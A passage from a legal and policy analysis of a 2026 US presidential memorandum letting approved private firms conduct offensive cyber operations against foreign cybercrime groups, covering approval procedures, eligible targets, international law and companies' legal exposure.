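A legal review follows if the operation is directed at a US person or otherwise involves the government's obligations under the Constitution, federal law or international law. Read literally, this condition covers most of the program's work, because entering a server in another country without that country's consent at least raises a question of sovereignty. The operation must then receive "any necessary authorization, judicial or otherwise," before the directors can approve it. The memorandum does not specify which operations need a court order.

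The firm's plan might need a warrant even though the gang is entirely foreign. Paul, Weiss warns that participating companies could count as "state actors," bound by the same constitutional rules as federal agents, so some surveillance might require one. The server probably holds files stolen from American victims, which the firm would copy along with the gang's own records. The operation would not target those victims, but the reviewers would still have to decide whether the firm may open the files and how long it may keep them. Cooper and Chertoff expect the rules for targeting US persons to resemble those of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which governs electronic surveillance for intelligence purposes.

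### The bar on critical outcomes

The ban on critical outcomes covers likely death or serious injury, and any effect that amounts to a use of force or armed attack under international law. International lawyers usually judge whether a cyber operation is a use of force by comparing its effects with those of a conventional attack. Wiping one rented server would almost certainly not qualify, but damaging the controls of the power station that supplies it might.

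The bar depends heavily on the meaning of "likely." Suppose the server also hosts a clinic's appointment system, and the reviewers estimate a one-in-ten chance that an outage would seriously harm a patient. The directors could conclude that such harm was possible but not likely, and approve the operation.

Many kinds of damage fall below this threshold. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law lists major service disruptions, lost or exposed data, harm to third-party infrastructure and substantial economic loss, and says the memorandum does not explain how the government would assess them. If wiping the server destroyed the online shops of 300 innocent businesses, it could ruin some of them without killing anyone or amounting to a use of force.

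PPD-20 required the president's specific approval for a wider range of operations. It covered any operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences," which included loss of life, significant property damage, serious harm to US foreign policy, serious economic impact on the United States and significant retaliation. An operation that risked a serious diplomatic crisis with the server's host country would therefore have needed the president's approval. Under the 2026 memorandum, the two directors can approve such an operation, provided nobody is likely to be hurt and it does not amount to a use of force.

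### Approval and action

If the proposal passes, the directors give the firm "written approval and direction." This document will probably matter more to the firm than the memorandum, because it sets the limits of the operation. It could name one server, a list of permitted tools and a period of 48 hours, or it could authorize action against "the group's infrastructure" for six months.

Suppose that once inside, the firm finds the address of a backup server in the same data center. Under the narrow approval, it would have to submit a new proposal, and the gang might move its files before the directors replied. Under the broad one, the firm could decide for itself to attack the second server. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law asks how much discretion a company may have, since federal policy limits the use of contractors for "inherently governmental functions," meaning work that only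 public officials should do. Choosing what to destroy in a foreign country seems close to such a function, and may be one.

The law firm Wiley Rein advises companies to document the government's permission for each activity. These records would help a firm show later that it had stayed within its instructions.

The public memorandum has no emergency procedure that lets a company act first and get approval afterward. PPD-20 had one for the government's own defensive operations. The defense secretary, or another department head with the right authority, could act against an imminent threat or ongoing attack without the president's prior approval, provided the action met certain conditions, including being nonlethal in purpose and limited in scope and duration. A participating company that discovers an imminent attack on critical infrastructure must notify the NCC immediately. It can continue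 lawful defensive work but cannot strike the attacker's server on its own initiative.

### When the company must stop

A company must stop if it discovers that its activity has exceeded the approved limits. The memorandum gives three examples: unintentionally targeting a US person, a system located in the United States, or a system that a US person controls. The company must then

- cease the operation,
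- carry out "minimization procedures," and
- immediately notify the NCC, which must notify the Justice Department.

The memorandum does not spell out the minimization procedures. In US surveillance law, the term refers to rules that limit how an agency keeps, uses and shares information about US persons.

The memorandum takes its definition of "US person" from Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence activities. The definition covers most companies incorporated in the United States, as well as citizens and permanent residents. Small hosting companies often lease their machines from larger providers, so the gang's server could be in a foreign data center but belong to an American cloud company. The question would go to legal review if the firm learned this in advance, but the firm would probably have to stop if it found out during the operation.

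The firm could also trigger the rule through the gang's other victims. Suppose the gang routes its traffic through hijacked computers, one of which belongs to a dentist in Ohio. If the firm followed a connection from the foreign server into the dentist's computer, it would have reached both a US person's system and a system in the United States. The wording appears to require the firm to halt the whole operation, not just leave that computer. The public text does not explain how the operation could resume.

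Stopping an operation partway can cause problems. A gang that notices a half-wiped server will know that somebody has been inside it, and may then destroy evidence or publish its victims' files. The procedures would need to specify whether the firm may spend a few more minutes removing its tools or must disconnect at once.

Foreign bystanders get less explicit protection. The rule's three examples all concern Americans, but they follow the words "such as," so the rule should apply to any activity outside the approved limits. For example, a firm approved to wipe only the part of a machine that a gang rents must stop if it brings down the whole machine. Other customers' losses would not require the firm to stop if the approval accepted that risk. The public text does not require anyone to notify those customers or the host country.

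The memorandum leaves a similar gap for operations that become dangerous. A company must notify the NCC immediately if it reasonably believes that an approved operation "may" result in a critical outcome. This is a lower threshold than the one for refusing approval, which applies only when such an outcome is likely. But the memorandum does not expressly require the company to pause the operation while it waits for an answer, as sensible procedures would.

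The stop rule also relies on the company to discover and report its own mistakes. A firm that might lose its contract has some reason not to look closely for them. If the companies' regular reports to the NCC had to include detailed activity logs, errors would be much harder to overlook. Cooper and Chertoff say it is unclear what the Justice Department would do after receiving a report, or what remedy the dentist in Ohio would have.

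After the operation, the firm would report what it did and what it learned about the gang, including the gang's effect on Americans and the economy. Wiley Rein's lawyers note that the criteria for each company's annual evaluation are still unclear. If companies are judged by the number of servers they disable, they will have a reason to choose easy targets.

### How earlier presidents handled approval

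Under PPD-20, a working group run by the White House's national security staff considered policy questions about effects operations, and disputes could go to committees of deputy secretaries and then cabinet members. Agencies had to coordinate with the State Department and the intelligence station chief in the country concerned. The directive also required the consent of any country where the government expected effects, unless an exception applied, such as self-defense, an approved military action or a decision by the president.

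PPD-20 probably would not have required the host country's consent before anyone wiped the gang's server. The directive largely exempted activities under law enforcement authorities, and the 2026 memorandum describes the program as part of operations "carried out by Federal law enforcement." Two of PPD-20's requirements still applied to law enforcement operations. The president had to approve those likely to have significant consequences, and agencies had to coordinate if an operation could be expected to harm another agency's. The new program keeps a version of the coordination requirement but not the requirement for presidential approval.

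National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which replaced PPD-20 in 2018, moved decisions about military operations to the Pentagon. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser at the time, described the earlier interagency process as "frozen solid." The text of NSPM-13 is classified, but Paul Ney, then the Defense Department's general counsel, said in a 2020 speech that it let "well-defined authorities" be delegated to the defense secretary for time-sensitive operations. Sean Plankey, a former White House and Cyber Command official, said it included checks and balances and did not let the Pentagon act unilaterally.

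The main dispute that followed was very similar to the case of the rented server. CyberScoop's *State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops* reported in 2022 that the State and Defense departments had been arguing over when to tell a country that the United States planned to disrupt an adversary's server on its territory. The Biden administration had reached an agreement to give the State Department more say, but the president had not yet signed it. Gary Corn, a former general counsel of Cyber Command, did not oppose all such notifications, but he argued that requiring the White House to decide case by case would defeat the purpose of delegating.

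Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, wanted broader and more senior review for operations that carried more diplomatic risk, caused more destruction or were more likely to set a precedent for other countries. This seems a better principle for the new program. Under the public memorandum, the same two officials would handle a proposal to copy a list of passwords from one server and a proposal to wipe a network that spans twenty countries.

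According to Wiley Rein's alert, the program's approval process resembles NSPM-13 in many respects. Both move approval away from the White House, but the program requires the directors to approve each operation in writing, which is closer to the case-by-case review that Corn wanted to avoid. The comparison may also become outdated. Before the March strategy came out, Briefly's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* reported that the administration planned to re-examine NSPM-13. No result of that review is publicly known.

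### Could two directors control every operation?

The operating procedures must ensure the government's "complete oversight and control" of the companies' performance. The directors' workload is an obvious obstacle to this. If one in a thousand complaints the FBI received in 2025 led to a proposal, the directors would receive about 1,000 a year, or four each working day. At 90 minutes per proposal, each director would spend six hours a day reading them, in addition to dealing with contracts, incidents and the companies. These figures are illustrative, and the real number of proposals could be much lower because many complaints involve the same groups.

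The government's own operations could also add to the demand for review. *New FBI cyber strategy seeks faster action against hackers, larger industry role* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the FBI wants to disrupt hackers more often. Its operations would need to be checked against the companies', presumably by many of the same officials who review the companies' proposals.

Staff could prepare the files and recommend a decision, but the memorandum requires the directors themselves to review every package. If the directors had five minutes for each, they would in practice be approving their staff's judgment. Automation could help with routine checks, such as whether an internet address is in the United States, but it could also increase the review workload. *License to Hack* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that autonomous hacking tools will quickly outpace human oversight.

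The memorandum does not define a package, so one could cover an entire campaign against a ransomware group, with dozens of servers. The directors would make fewer decisions and save a lot of time, but they would know less about each server when they signed. PPD-20 suggests a more careful way to save time, since it called for policy decisions broad enough to guide later proposals "with the same operational and risk parameters." The directors could examine the first operation against a rented server closely, record their reasons, and then review similar proposals more quickly, leaving most of their time for cases involving shared machines or uncertain ownership.

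None of this would give the government control while an operation is under way. The memorandum requires federal supervision but does not require an official to be in the room or to watch the operator's screen. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law asks who would deal with companies from day to day and who would make decisions when conditions changed quickly. If there were a few dozen operations a year, the government could assign an official to follow each one live, with the power to halt it. For a thousand, it would need a large operations staff or have to rely mainly on the companies' own logs and reports.

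## Which groups may be attacked, and what if a government stands behind them?

A participating company may act against any foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against the US government, a US person or US interests, with two exceptions. The White House memorandum rules out any group that is itself one of a foreign state's institutions, and any group that such a state "wholly" directs. Officials must assume that a group is neither unless "clear intelligence" establishes the connection.

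Most of the difficult cases depend on the word "wholly." A gang that hacks for an intelligence service on some days and steals for itself on others is not wholly under the service's direction, so it can be a target group. A gang can also be a target group if a government pays or protects it but lets it choose its own victims.

Much of the early commentary misread which groups the memorandum covers. CSIS wrote that it "expressly forbids going after state-associated groups," and Stanciuc (2026), in *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations*, reported that it excluded state-backed hackers. *United States President Authorizes Private Sector Cyber Operations Program* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes the targets as "non-government groups," which is closer but obscures the many groups that work for a government part of the time. *The White House Authorized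 Private Hack-Back*, a critical essay by the former head of a firm that tested NATO governments' defenses, is more accurate. It argues that the definition of targets was deliberately written to include most state proxies.

The administration had a reason to include groups with foreign state support. Its March executive order said such groups often carry out ransomware, phishing and financial fraud, according to Orrick's *White House releases cybercrime executive order and strategy document* (2026). A program that excluded them all would miss much of that problem. Cooper and Chertoff think the presumption may signal that disrupting state proxies is a priority.

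### How the presumption works

The presumption matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. If analysts see a 60 percent chance that a foreign military runs a ransomware gang, they probably don't have "clear intelligence" of it, so the gang would remain an eligible target.

The public text does not define "clear." It also does not require anyone to look for evidence before relying on the presumption, so a hasty review that finds nothing could be enough to approve a target. The operating procedures or the classified annex may fill these gaps.

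The presumption covers only the link to a government. Officials still need grounds to believe that a group is foreign and commits cyber-enabled crime against US interests. They can also reject an eligible target for diplomatic reasons, since the State Department takes part in deconfliction.

CSIS warns that working out a group's ties to a state could take months of intelligence work, by which time the chance to act may have passed. Its analysts want the government to draw up a whitelist of potential targets and share the supporting intelligence with participating companies. A list would spare companies much of the guesswork, but officials would have to keep revising it because, as the British think tank Chatham House (2026) points out, relations between states and their proxies change. For example, the Russian defense ministry took over many of the Wagner mercenary group's African operations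 after the group's leader died in 2023.

### From ransomware gangs to cartels

Companies may not attack the Russian hacking unit Sandworm, because it belongs to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Evil Corp, a Russian cybercrime organization, probably qualifies as a target group. The US Treasury Department says Evil Corp's alleged leader, Maksim Yakubets, worked for the Federal Security Service (FSB) and took on projects for the Russian state while the organization carried out attacks for money. Clear intelligence about those projects would not rule out Evil Corp as a target, because state work was only part of what it did.

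LockBit, a ransomware operation that supplies its tools to other criminals, is an easier case. Chatham House considers it unlikely that the Russian state controls such groups closely enough to be legally responsible for them. Russian officials may tolerate or shelter them, but this does not amount to running them.

The best Chinese example is i-Soon, a contractor whose employees the Justice Department indicted in March 2025. According to *The White House Authorized Private Hack-Back*, i-Soon hacked both at the direction of two Chinese ministries and on its own initiative, selling access to compromised email accounts from a price list. The essay concludes that i-Soon would be an eligible target even if American officials knew about its work for the ministries.

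State employees who steal on the side are harder to classify. A Chinese military hacking unit is part of the government, but several of its members could also run a fraud business that counts as a separate foreign group. If they used the same servers for both jobs, a company that wiped the fraud business's files might also destroy a military operation.

North Korea's theft units fall outside the program, although their work looks like ordinary crime. Chatham House classes Bureau 121, a hacking unit of the country's Reconnaissance General Bureau, as an organ of the state. *Trump's Private Hacker Memo Is the Right Idea* (Uren, 2026) reports that North Korea stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025. Bybit has recovered $48 million and is suing the North Korean government. A company in the program could not hack the unit responsible, but it might be able to act against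 independent criminals who help launder the money.

The scam compounds of Southeast Asia raise the opposite problem, because criminals there may have more influence over officials than officials have over them. CSIS reports that the compounds are thought to have ties to the Cambodian and Thai ruling elite, or at least its tacit approval. *Private Sector Hackers*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, adds that US authorities have accused several politicians in the region of profiting from the compounds and protecting them. Steptoe asks when a government becomes so corrupt that the criminals count as state-controlled. Under the memorandum's wording, a compound does not become a government operation just because a minister takes a share of its profits. It would remain eligible for attack, though attacking it could still anger the minister.

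Mexican cartels are not part of the Mexican government, but a cartel qualifies only if it commits cyber-enabled crime against US interests. The memorandum does not define "cyber-enabled crime," and drug trafficking alone would not clearly count. CSIS notes that cartels have used spyware, malware and cryptocurrency. If a cartel qualified because of an online fraud scheme, for example, the public definition of eligible groups would not limit operations to the people running that scheme.

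Companies may be less willing than the administration to take on cartels. CSIS suggests that some firms could join for patriotic reasons and then reconsider whether "narco-terrorists" are a national security threat they should be fighting.

### Russia and the problem of proof

In Defense One's August article *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program*, Michael Daniel, the former White House cybersecurity coordinator, said that determining a hacker's exact relationship with the Russian government "is often impossible." Justin Sherman, who runs the research firm Global Cyber Strategies, said the Kremlin keeps some of the ambiguity on purpose because that gives it more hackers to use.

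Sherman also warned that neither a gang's contacts with the FSB nor a Russian agency's use of criminals' tools proves that the state directs or controls the criminals. The Yahoo breach, which Defense One recounts, involved both state work and private crime. The Justice Department alleged in 2017 that two FSB officers gave the hackers orders and protected them, and that one of the hackers also broke into other systems to make money.

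Companies and the government each have only part of the evidence about a gang's ties to a state. A security firm may know the gang's servers and tools well but lack intercepted messages between the gang and an FSB officer. The agencies that hold those messages are limited in what they can share or declassify. Sherman said that with incomplete information, "you're bound to get it wrong some of the time."

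Chris Painter, a former State Department cyber coordinator, thought the program would work best if the government chose the targets, using intelligence from companies and its own agencies. Under the memorandum, companies propose operations instead, so a firm may choose a target before anyone with access to the relevant secrets has looked at it.

The administration has not explained publicly how it will handle such cases. The Department of Homeland Security did not answer Defense One's questions about how it would tell Russian criminals from state-linked hackers, or who would be responsible for a mistake. White House spokesperson Lauren Bis responded to the same questions by citing Americans' losses and promising to dismantle the criminal groups. The Justice and State departments did not comment.

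Diplomacy could also protect a Russian gang from attack, even if it meets the definition. Trump and President Vladimir Putin agreed in July to stay in contact, and Trump has been trying to broker an end to the war in Ukraine. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth briefly paused Cyber Command's operations against Russia during talks on Ukraine, a pause Representative Don Bacon later confirmed. Painter expected any similar caution to affect the program.

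Daniel saw a possible advantage in the ambiguity. If a company disrupted a known criminal gang, Moscow could either stay silent or object and risk exposing its ties to the gang. But he said the United States would have to choose its targets carefully, because accidentally hitting undercover intelligence officers could have much greater consequences.

### When a contractor's hack becomes an American act

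The link between a government and its hackers matters for the United States too. In an article on private contractors, the legal scholar Maddocks explains that a state is responsible under international law for the conduct of a contractor it hires if that conduct is attributable to the state and breaches one of the state's international obligations.

The rules on attribution come from the Articles on State Responsibility, drafted by the UN's International Law Commission. Many governments treat these rules as binding customary law. Brazil said in 2021 that they also apply to cyber operations, according to CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research center that collects such statements.

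Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice has required "effective control," so a government that only suggests targets or supplies money is not responsible under Article 8. Article 5 covers private bodies that a country's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a company that performs public security functions.

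The program seems to fit Article 8 almost exactly. Chatham House gives hiring a cybersecurity company to install malware as an example of conduct the article covers. The executive directors must approve each operation in writing and direct the company, which goes well beyond suggesting a target. Article 5 might also apply if the memorandum and a company's contract count as a legal grant of governmental authority, but this is less certain.

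The program's domestic and international aims conflict, as *The White House Authorized Private Hack-Back* argues. Participating companies need federal control to hack legally under US law, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts the authorized work of government agencies but not private hacking. But the same control makes their operations abroad acts of the United States.

The argument is persuasive on attribution, though it does not show that any particular operation would be illegal. The arrangement also gives an injured country a government to complain to, which it would not have if a company hacked on its own authority. Washington can no longer treat an approved attack as a private company's affair.

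The United States could also be responsible for the actions of a company that disobeyed it. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for what an Article 5 body does in its official capacity, even if the body exceeds its instructions. A company that wiped the wrong server might therefore lose its protection under US law even though international law still treated the act as that of the United States. If only Article 8 applied, US responsibility for the unauthorized actions would be easier to dispute.

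International law also uses a different test from the memorandum's, because it assigns responsibility for particular conduct instead of classifying whole groups. If the FSB ordered a gang to break into an American power company and controlled the operation, Russia could be responsible for that attack even if the gang spent the rest of the year stealing credit cards. The gang would still be a criminal target group under the memorandum, so officials could not infer from a group's eligibility as a target that no state was responsible for what it did.

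### Does breaking in violate sovereignty?

According to *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber*, governments generally accept that a cyber operation is a use of force if it causes death, injury or significant destruction. They also widely agree that states may not coerce one another in matters such as elections, for instance by altering recorded votes. A company that copied a gang's files from a rented server would neither cause such harm nor coerce a state.

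The dispute is about whether entering a computer in another country without permission is unlawful in itself. In 2016 Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said that remote operations on another state's territory did not automatically violate international law, especially if they had little or no effect there. Visek (2024) notes in *International Law and Cyberspace* that Egan also accepted that some operations could be illegal without amounting to a use of force. Egan did not specify exactly when an operation becomes illegal.

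Other governments give more weight to territorial sovereignty. The African Union's position, quoted in CCDCOE's *Scenario 02*, is that states must respect it even when responding to another state's unlawful cyber operation. UN negotiations have not settled the matter. One long-running process failed in 2017, and another ended in March 2021 without agreement on how international law applies, according to Goldsmith and Loomis in *“Defend Forward” and Sovereignty*.

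FBI hacking raised the same concern. *Transnational Government Hacking* (2020) cites warnings, including submissions by Google and the Center for Democracy & Technology, that a proposed change to the federal rules on criminal procedure would lead American investigators to violate other countries' sovereignty when they searched devices abroad. Using a contractor does not avoid the problem if the contractor's search counts as the government's.

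On the American view, then, quietly copying files from a foreign server may be lawful, while wiping the server is harder to defend. The memorandum requires the program to comply with the country's international obligations but does not explain which legal justification would cover destructive operations. Each of the usual ones has a weakness:

- **Consent:** The host country could agree to the operation, but a government that shelters the criminals probably wouldn't.
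- **Countermeasures:** A state may take otherwise unlawful steps to make another state stop its own unlawful conduct. This fits poorly with a program that presumes its targets are not under a state's direction.
- **Failure to stop the criminals:** France and Switzerland accept countermeasures against a state that neglects a duty to prevent harmful cyber activity from its territory. According to Chatham House, however, the United States does not regard that duty as binding customary law.
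- **Necessity:** A state facing grave and imminent peril may act against a private group if it has no other way to protect an essential interest. Ordinary fraud would rarely meet this standard, though an attack on a hospital network might.

The administration's simplest argument would be that an operation broke no rule. That might work for surveillance, but it would be harder to maintain the more damage a company did. A finding that an operation was unlawful would also raise the issue of proxies, because a UN expert group said in 2015 that states must not use them to commit internationally wrongful cyber acts.

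### Retaliation, bystanders and imitation

The day after the signing, *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) reported warnings about escalation. Criminals might attack a company that disrupted their business, or threaten its staff. A government could go further and seize the company's local assets, revoke its licenses or shut it out of public contracts, as *The White House Authorized Private Hack-Back* points out. It could also send its own hackers after the company.

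Keeping a company's role secret would offer only limited protection. Painter said companies could "paint the target on themselves" and that an adversary could expose them even if their contracts required silence. Steptoe warns that adversaries might also step up attacks on American infrastructure, which would harm companies that had never joined the program.

The public memorandum sets up no dedicated channel for calming a dispute with another government. A foreign ministry could still call an American embassy for an urgent explanation, but no rule requires officials to preserve evidence while the two governments talk. A company could do little on its own because it has no authority to negotiate for the United States.

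Foreign bystanders could suffer even if an operation went as planned. Criminals may be using a server they hijacked from a Dutch dental practice or a Brazilian logistics company, and wiping it would harm the owner a second time. Steptoe adds that legal protection for participating companies could leave innocent foreign firms unable to recover their losses in court.

Insurance might not pay either. Standalone cyber policies in the Lloyd's of London market exclude some state-backed attacks, and under many of the model clauses the main evidence is the affected country's government's conclusion about who was behind the attack. If the Dutch government attributed the dentist's loss to the United States, the insurer could use that finding to resist the claim. Policy wording varies, so *The White House Authorized Private Hack-Back* says only that the risk of uninsured loss is greater.

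Workers in the scam compounds may themselves be victims. The UN Human Rights Office reported in August 2023 that criminals were holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia and forcing them to run scams. Cutting a compound's internet connection could expose these workers to violence for missing their quotas. If reviewers thought serious injury likely, the bar on critical outcomes should stop the operation, but they would have to consider how guards might react as well as the direct effects of the code.

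The program's most lasting effect could be that other governments imitate it. *The White House Authorized Private Hack-Back*, whose author spent eleven years advising governments against using private firms for offensive operations, says that pointing to American opposition worked when other arguments failed. A government in Ankara, Delhi or Riyadh could now cite the American program as a model.

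The definition would be awkward for American companies if another country copied it. A participating company is neither an institutional part of the US government nor, if it has other customers, wholly operated by it. If China adopted the same wording and called the company's intrusions crimes, Chinese contractors could treat the company as a criminal group. US prosecutors would also find it harder to explain why i-Soon's work for Chinese ministries was criminal while an American contractor's work for the Justice Department was legitimate, even though the laws they apply have not changed.

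Offensive cyber skills could spread to other countries, as could the policy itself. Steptoe notes that foreign governments already hire former American cyber personnel, sometimes in violation of export controls. The program could give more people experience breaking into live systems, and it is unclear what limits they would face after leaving.

### The case that the risks are manageable

Uren considers the fears of escalation "overblown." In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya worms, which Western governments attributed to North Korea and Russia respectively, spread around the world. NotPetya alone caused roughly $10 billion in damage. Uren thinks neither attack caused significant problems for the government behind it. He also doubts that any government would complain about someone hacking criminals on its territory, and he thinks good operational security can protect companies' staff.

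These precedents suggest that a government hit by a damaging cyberattack will often avoid a major confrontation with another state, but they are less reassuring for the companies. A government that wants to avoid a wider conflict might still arrest a contractor's employee or ban its products, since either is a much smaller step than confronting the United States.

The program's safeguards should prevent some errors. Cooper and Chertoff think the bar on critical outcomes is probably meant to avoid escalation, and the directors review each operation and can reject a risky target. Uren argues that intelligence agencies will also want to check proposals carefully to keep companies from interfering with their work. These checks work best when an agency already knows about a target's ties to a state. The bar on critical outcomes would not stop an operation that erased an intelligence officer's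 laptop without wider harm, though a foreign government might take that very seriously.

Supporters also argue that caution has failed. Sherman thinks the United States is overdue to reconsider its assumptions about restraint and should do more to counter Russian cyber activity. CSIS expects larger and faster operations against criminals to also send a signal to hostile states. Even *The White House Authorized Private Hack-Back* concedes that the usual legal channels barely function where the problem is worst. Some governments leave American requests for help unanswered for years, and others warn the suspect. This is a good reason to look for alternatives, but it does not show that hacking by contractors would deter anyone.

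### What foreign governments have said

No allied or rival government is known to have commented publicly on the memorandum itself. Allies have reason to care because criminals often rent servers in their territory, and an American company could spoil a local police investigation. The memorandum lists no foreign partners among the agencies for deconfliction, although the State Department or the FBI could consult them.

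In March, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to reported talks between the Pentagon and AI companies about how to search Chinese power grids and other networks for weaknesses. She called the United States "the leading source of instability in cyberspace" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). The reported talks concerned military preparations against a state, not operations against criminals.

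Another Chinese spokesperson, Lin Jian, criticized the United States on 27 August, two weeks after the signing. The Justice Department had just seized internet domains that it said Chinese state-sponsored hackers used. Lin said the allegations lacked evidence and called the United States "the world's biggest hacking and surveillance empire," according to Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026). A court had authorized the seizures, which were not part of the program. If China protests over domain seizures, it may well object when a contractor hacks a group with ties to a Chinese ministry, despite Uren's doubts.

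On 27 November, a Russian Foreign Ministry official accused Microsoft and Apple of supporting Ukrainian hackers and described such cyberattacks as aggression by the "collective West," according to Kommersant's *МИД России обвинил Microsoft и Apple в поддержке украинских хакеров* (2026). The accusation did not concern the US program, but it suggests that Moscow might blame well-known American companies for an operation whether or not they had joined the program.

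## What protects a company from prosecution and lawsuits?

The memorandum does not give participating companies immunity or promise to cover their losses, so they would have to rely on existing law and whatever terms they could negotiate. Existing law protects a company best when it is sued or prosecuted in an American court for doing exactly what the government lawfully told it to do. A company that exceeds its orders has much less protection. No American law can stop a foreign prosecutor from charging a participating company's staff, even if the company followed its orders.

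Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said in August that the memorandum creates no new authorities and cannot override statutes such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), according to the Institute for Security and Technology's webinar summary, *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). The White House text supports his view, since it orders the NCC to run the program in accordance with the CFAA.

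The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote that the memorandum "purports to provide federal prosecution immunity," but the public text contains no such provision. Cooley's client alert *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* interprets the memorandum's disclaimer of enforceable rights to mean that a company could not use the memorandum to make the government pay a claim against the company.

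### The federal anti-hacking law

Section 1030(a) of title 18 of the US Code lists the crimes under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). A surveillance operation fits the crime of unauthorized access, and most effects operations fit the crime of intentional damage. The law also covers foreign computers if their use affects US commerce or communications.

A participating company therefore needs an exemption. Section 1030(f) of the CFAA exempts "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a law enforcement agency or a US intelligence agency. The memorandum uses nearly the same words to describe the program's operations. Paul, Weiss thinks this wording shows that the White House wants the exemption to cover those operations. Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) also traces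 the language to section 1030(f).

The argument that the exemption covers contractors is fairly strong. An agency can act only through people, and the exemption applies to an agency's "activity," not to a class of employees. If the Justice Department approves the target and method and supervises the work, the contractor's intrusion is plausibly the department's own activity.

But section 1030(f) does not mention contractors, and the argument weakens as the government supervises them less. The exemption also covers only "lawfully authorized" activity and gives agencies no new power, so the authority for an operation must come from elsewhere. If an operation needed a warrant and nobody obtained one, the exemption might not apply even though both executive directors had signed. The exemption may also fit destructive operations less easily than spying. Wiping a server sounds "protective" when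 it stops an attack in progress, but not when it punishes a gang for last year's attacks.

No court has squarely decided whether the exemption covers private companies, according to Cooper and Chertoff, because the question has hardly come up. Law enforcement agencies usually take down botnets with a court order or help from foreign partners, so they have not needed to rely on the exemption alone. The Justice Department also has little reason to prosecute its own contractor. The first test could well be a civil suit, and Cooley warns that the company would then have to litigate the exemption's scope at its own expense.

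Much of this uncertainty would disappear if federal employees did the hacking. Mayer Brown thinks the memorandum's reference to operations by the departments' "personnel" suggests that they will, though most of the text suggests that companies will do it.

A company that stays on good terms with the Justice Department is unlikely to face federal charges soon. But federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring a case, so a company that hacked a server in 2027 could face charges in 2031, under a different president. Cooper and Chertoff write that no immunity doctrine covers federal criminal liability, so the government would have to address that liability in the contract or a side letter. Courts do, though, recognize a narrow defense for people who reasonably relied on an official's assurance that their conduct was legal. Written approval from both directors would be good evidence for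 this defense if the company did only what they approved.

The exemption also covers only section 1030, so an operator that intercepted a gang's messages as members sent them would need a separate justification under the federal wiretap law. Companies might also lose powers they have now. An email provider can monitor its own network to protect itself, but Bailey pointed out that a provider acting as a proxy for the government loses some of these powers, because Congress did not intend them as a way around the Fourth Amendment's limits on government searches.

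### State prosecutors

Every state has its own computer-crime law, and section 1030(f) does not exempt anyone from these. A state might claim jurisdiction because the operator worked there or because the damaged computer or its owner was there. A presidential pardon would not help, since it covers only federal crimes.

The best available defense is Supremacy Clause immunity, which protects federal officers from state prosecution for doing their jobs. It dates to the 1890 Supreme Court case *In re Neagle*. David Neagle, a deputy US marshal guarding one of the justices, shot and killed a man who had attacked the justice. California charged him with murder. The Court upheld his release, reasoning that a state could not punish an officer for an act that federal law authorized and that went no further than was necessary and proper.

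Cooper and Chertoff consider it unclear whether this immunity extends to private actors. A company could argue that it should, because otherwise a state that may not prosecute a federal officer could block the same operation by prosecuting the contractor who carried it out. In April 2026, the Supreme Court's decision in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, a civil case, gave the counterargument some support. The Court repeated an older statement that those who contract to serve the government "do not perform governmental functions," and added that states can generally regulate federal contractors on the same terms as any other private company, unless a statute provides otherwise. The Court was not considering criminal immunity, but a state hacking law that applies to everyone seems to fit that description.

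A federal statute lets a defendant who acted under a federal officer move a state case to federal court, but a company that did so would still need a defense.

### Lawsuits in American courts

A person can sue under the CFAA only if they have suffered certain kinds of harm, such as losses of at least $5,000 in a year or interference with somebody's medical care. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) also lists state-law claims for property damage, negligence, trespass and breach of contract. Crowell & Moring also mentions intellectual property suits.

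A federal employee who made the same mistake would be much better protected from lawsuits. The Federal Tort Claims Act generally requires people injured by an employee's negligence to sue the government instead of the employee. The Act does not cover contractors, who must rely on defenses that courts have developed.

The most useful of these comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). A company hired by the government to build dikes in the Missouri River washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm. The Supreme Court held that the company was not liable, because the government had the power to authorize the work and the company had done what it was told. A contractor loses this defense if it exceeded its authority or if the government could not validly give it that authority.

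In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *GEO Group v. Menocal* that *Yearsley* gives a contractor a defense on the merits, meaning an argument that it acted lawfully, rather than immunity from being sued. The case concerned a private immigration detention center that made detainees clean common areas without pay and paid others $1 a day for work such as preparing food. If a trial judge rejects the *Yearsley* defense, the contractor has to go through the rest of the case before it can appeal. A participating company could therefore spend months handing over documents about a covert operation, even if it eventually won.

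The trial judge in the GEO case had rejected the defense because the company had developed those work rules independently and the government's contract did not require them. This reasoning is a serious problem for a program that is supposed to draw on private ingenuity. If the directors approve a result and leave the method to the company, an injured person can argue that the method was the company's own choice. Bailey said companies are protected only if they follow the government's directions with no discretion.

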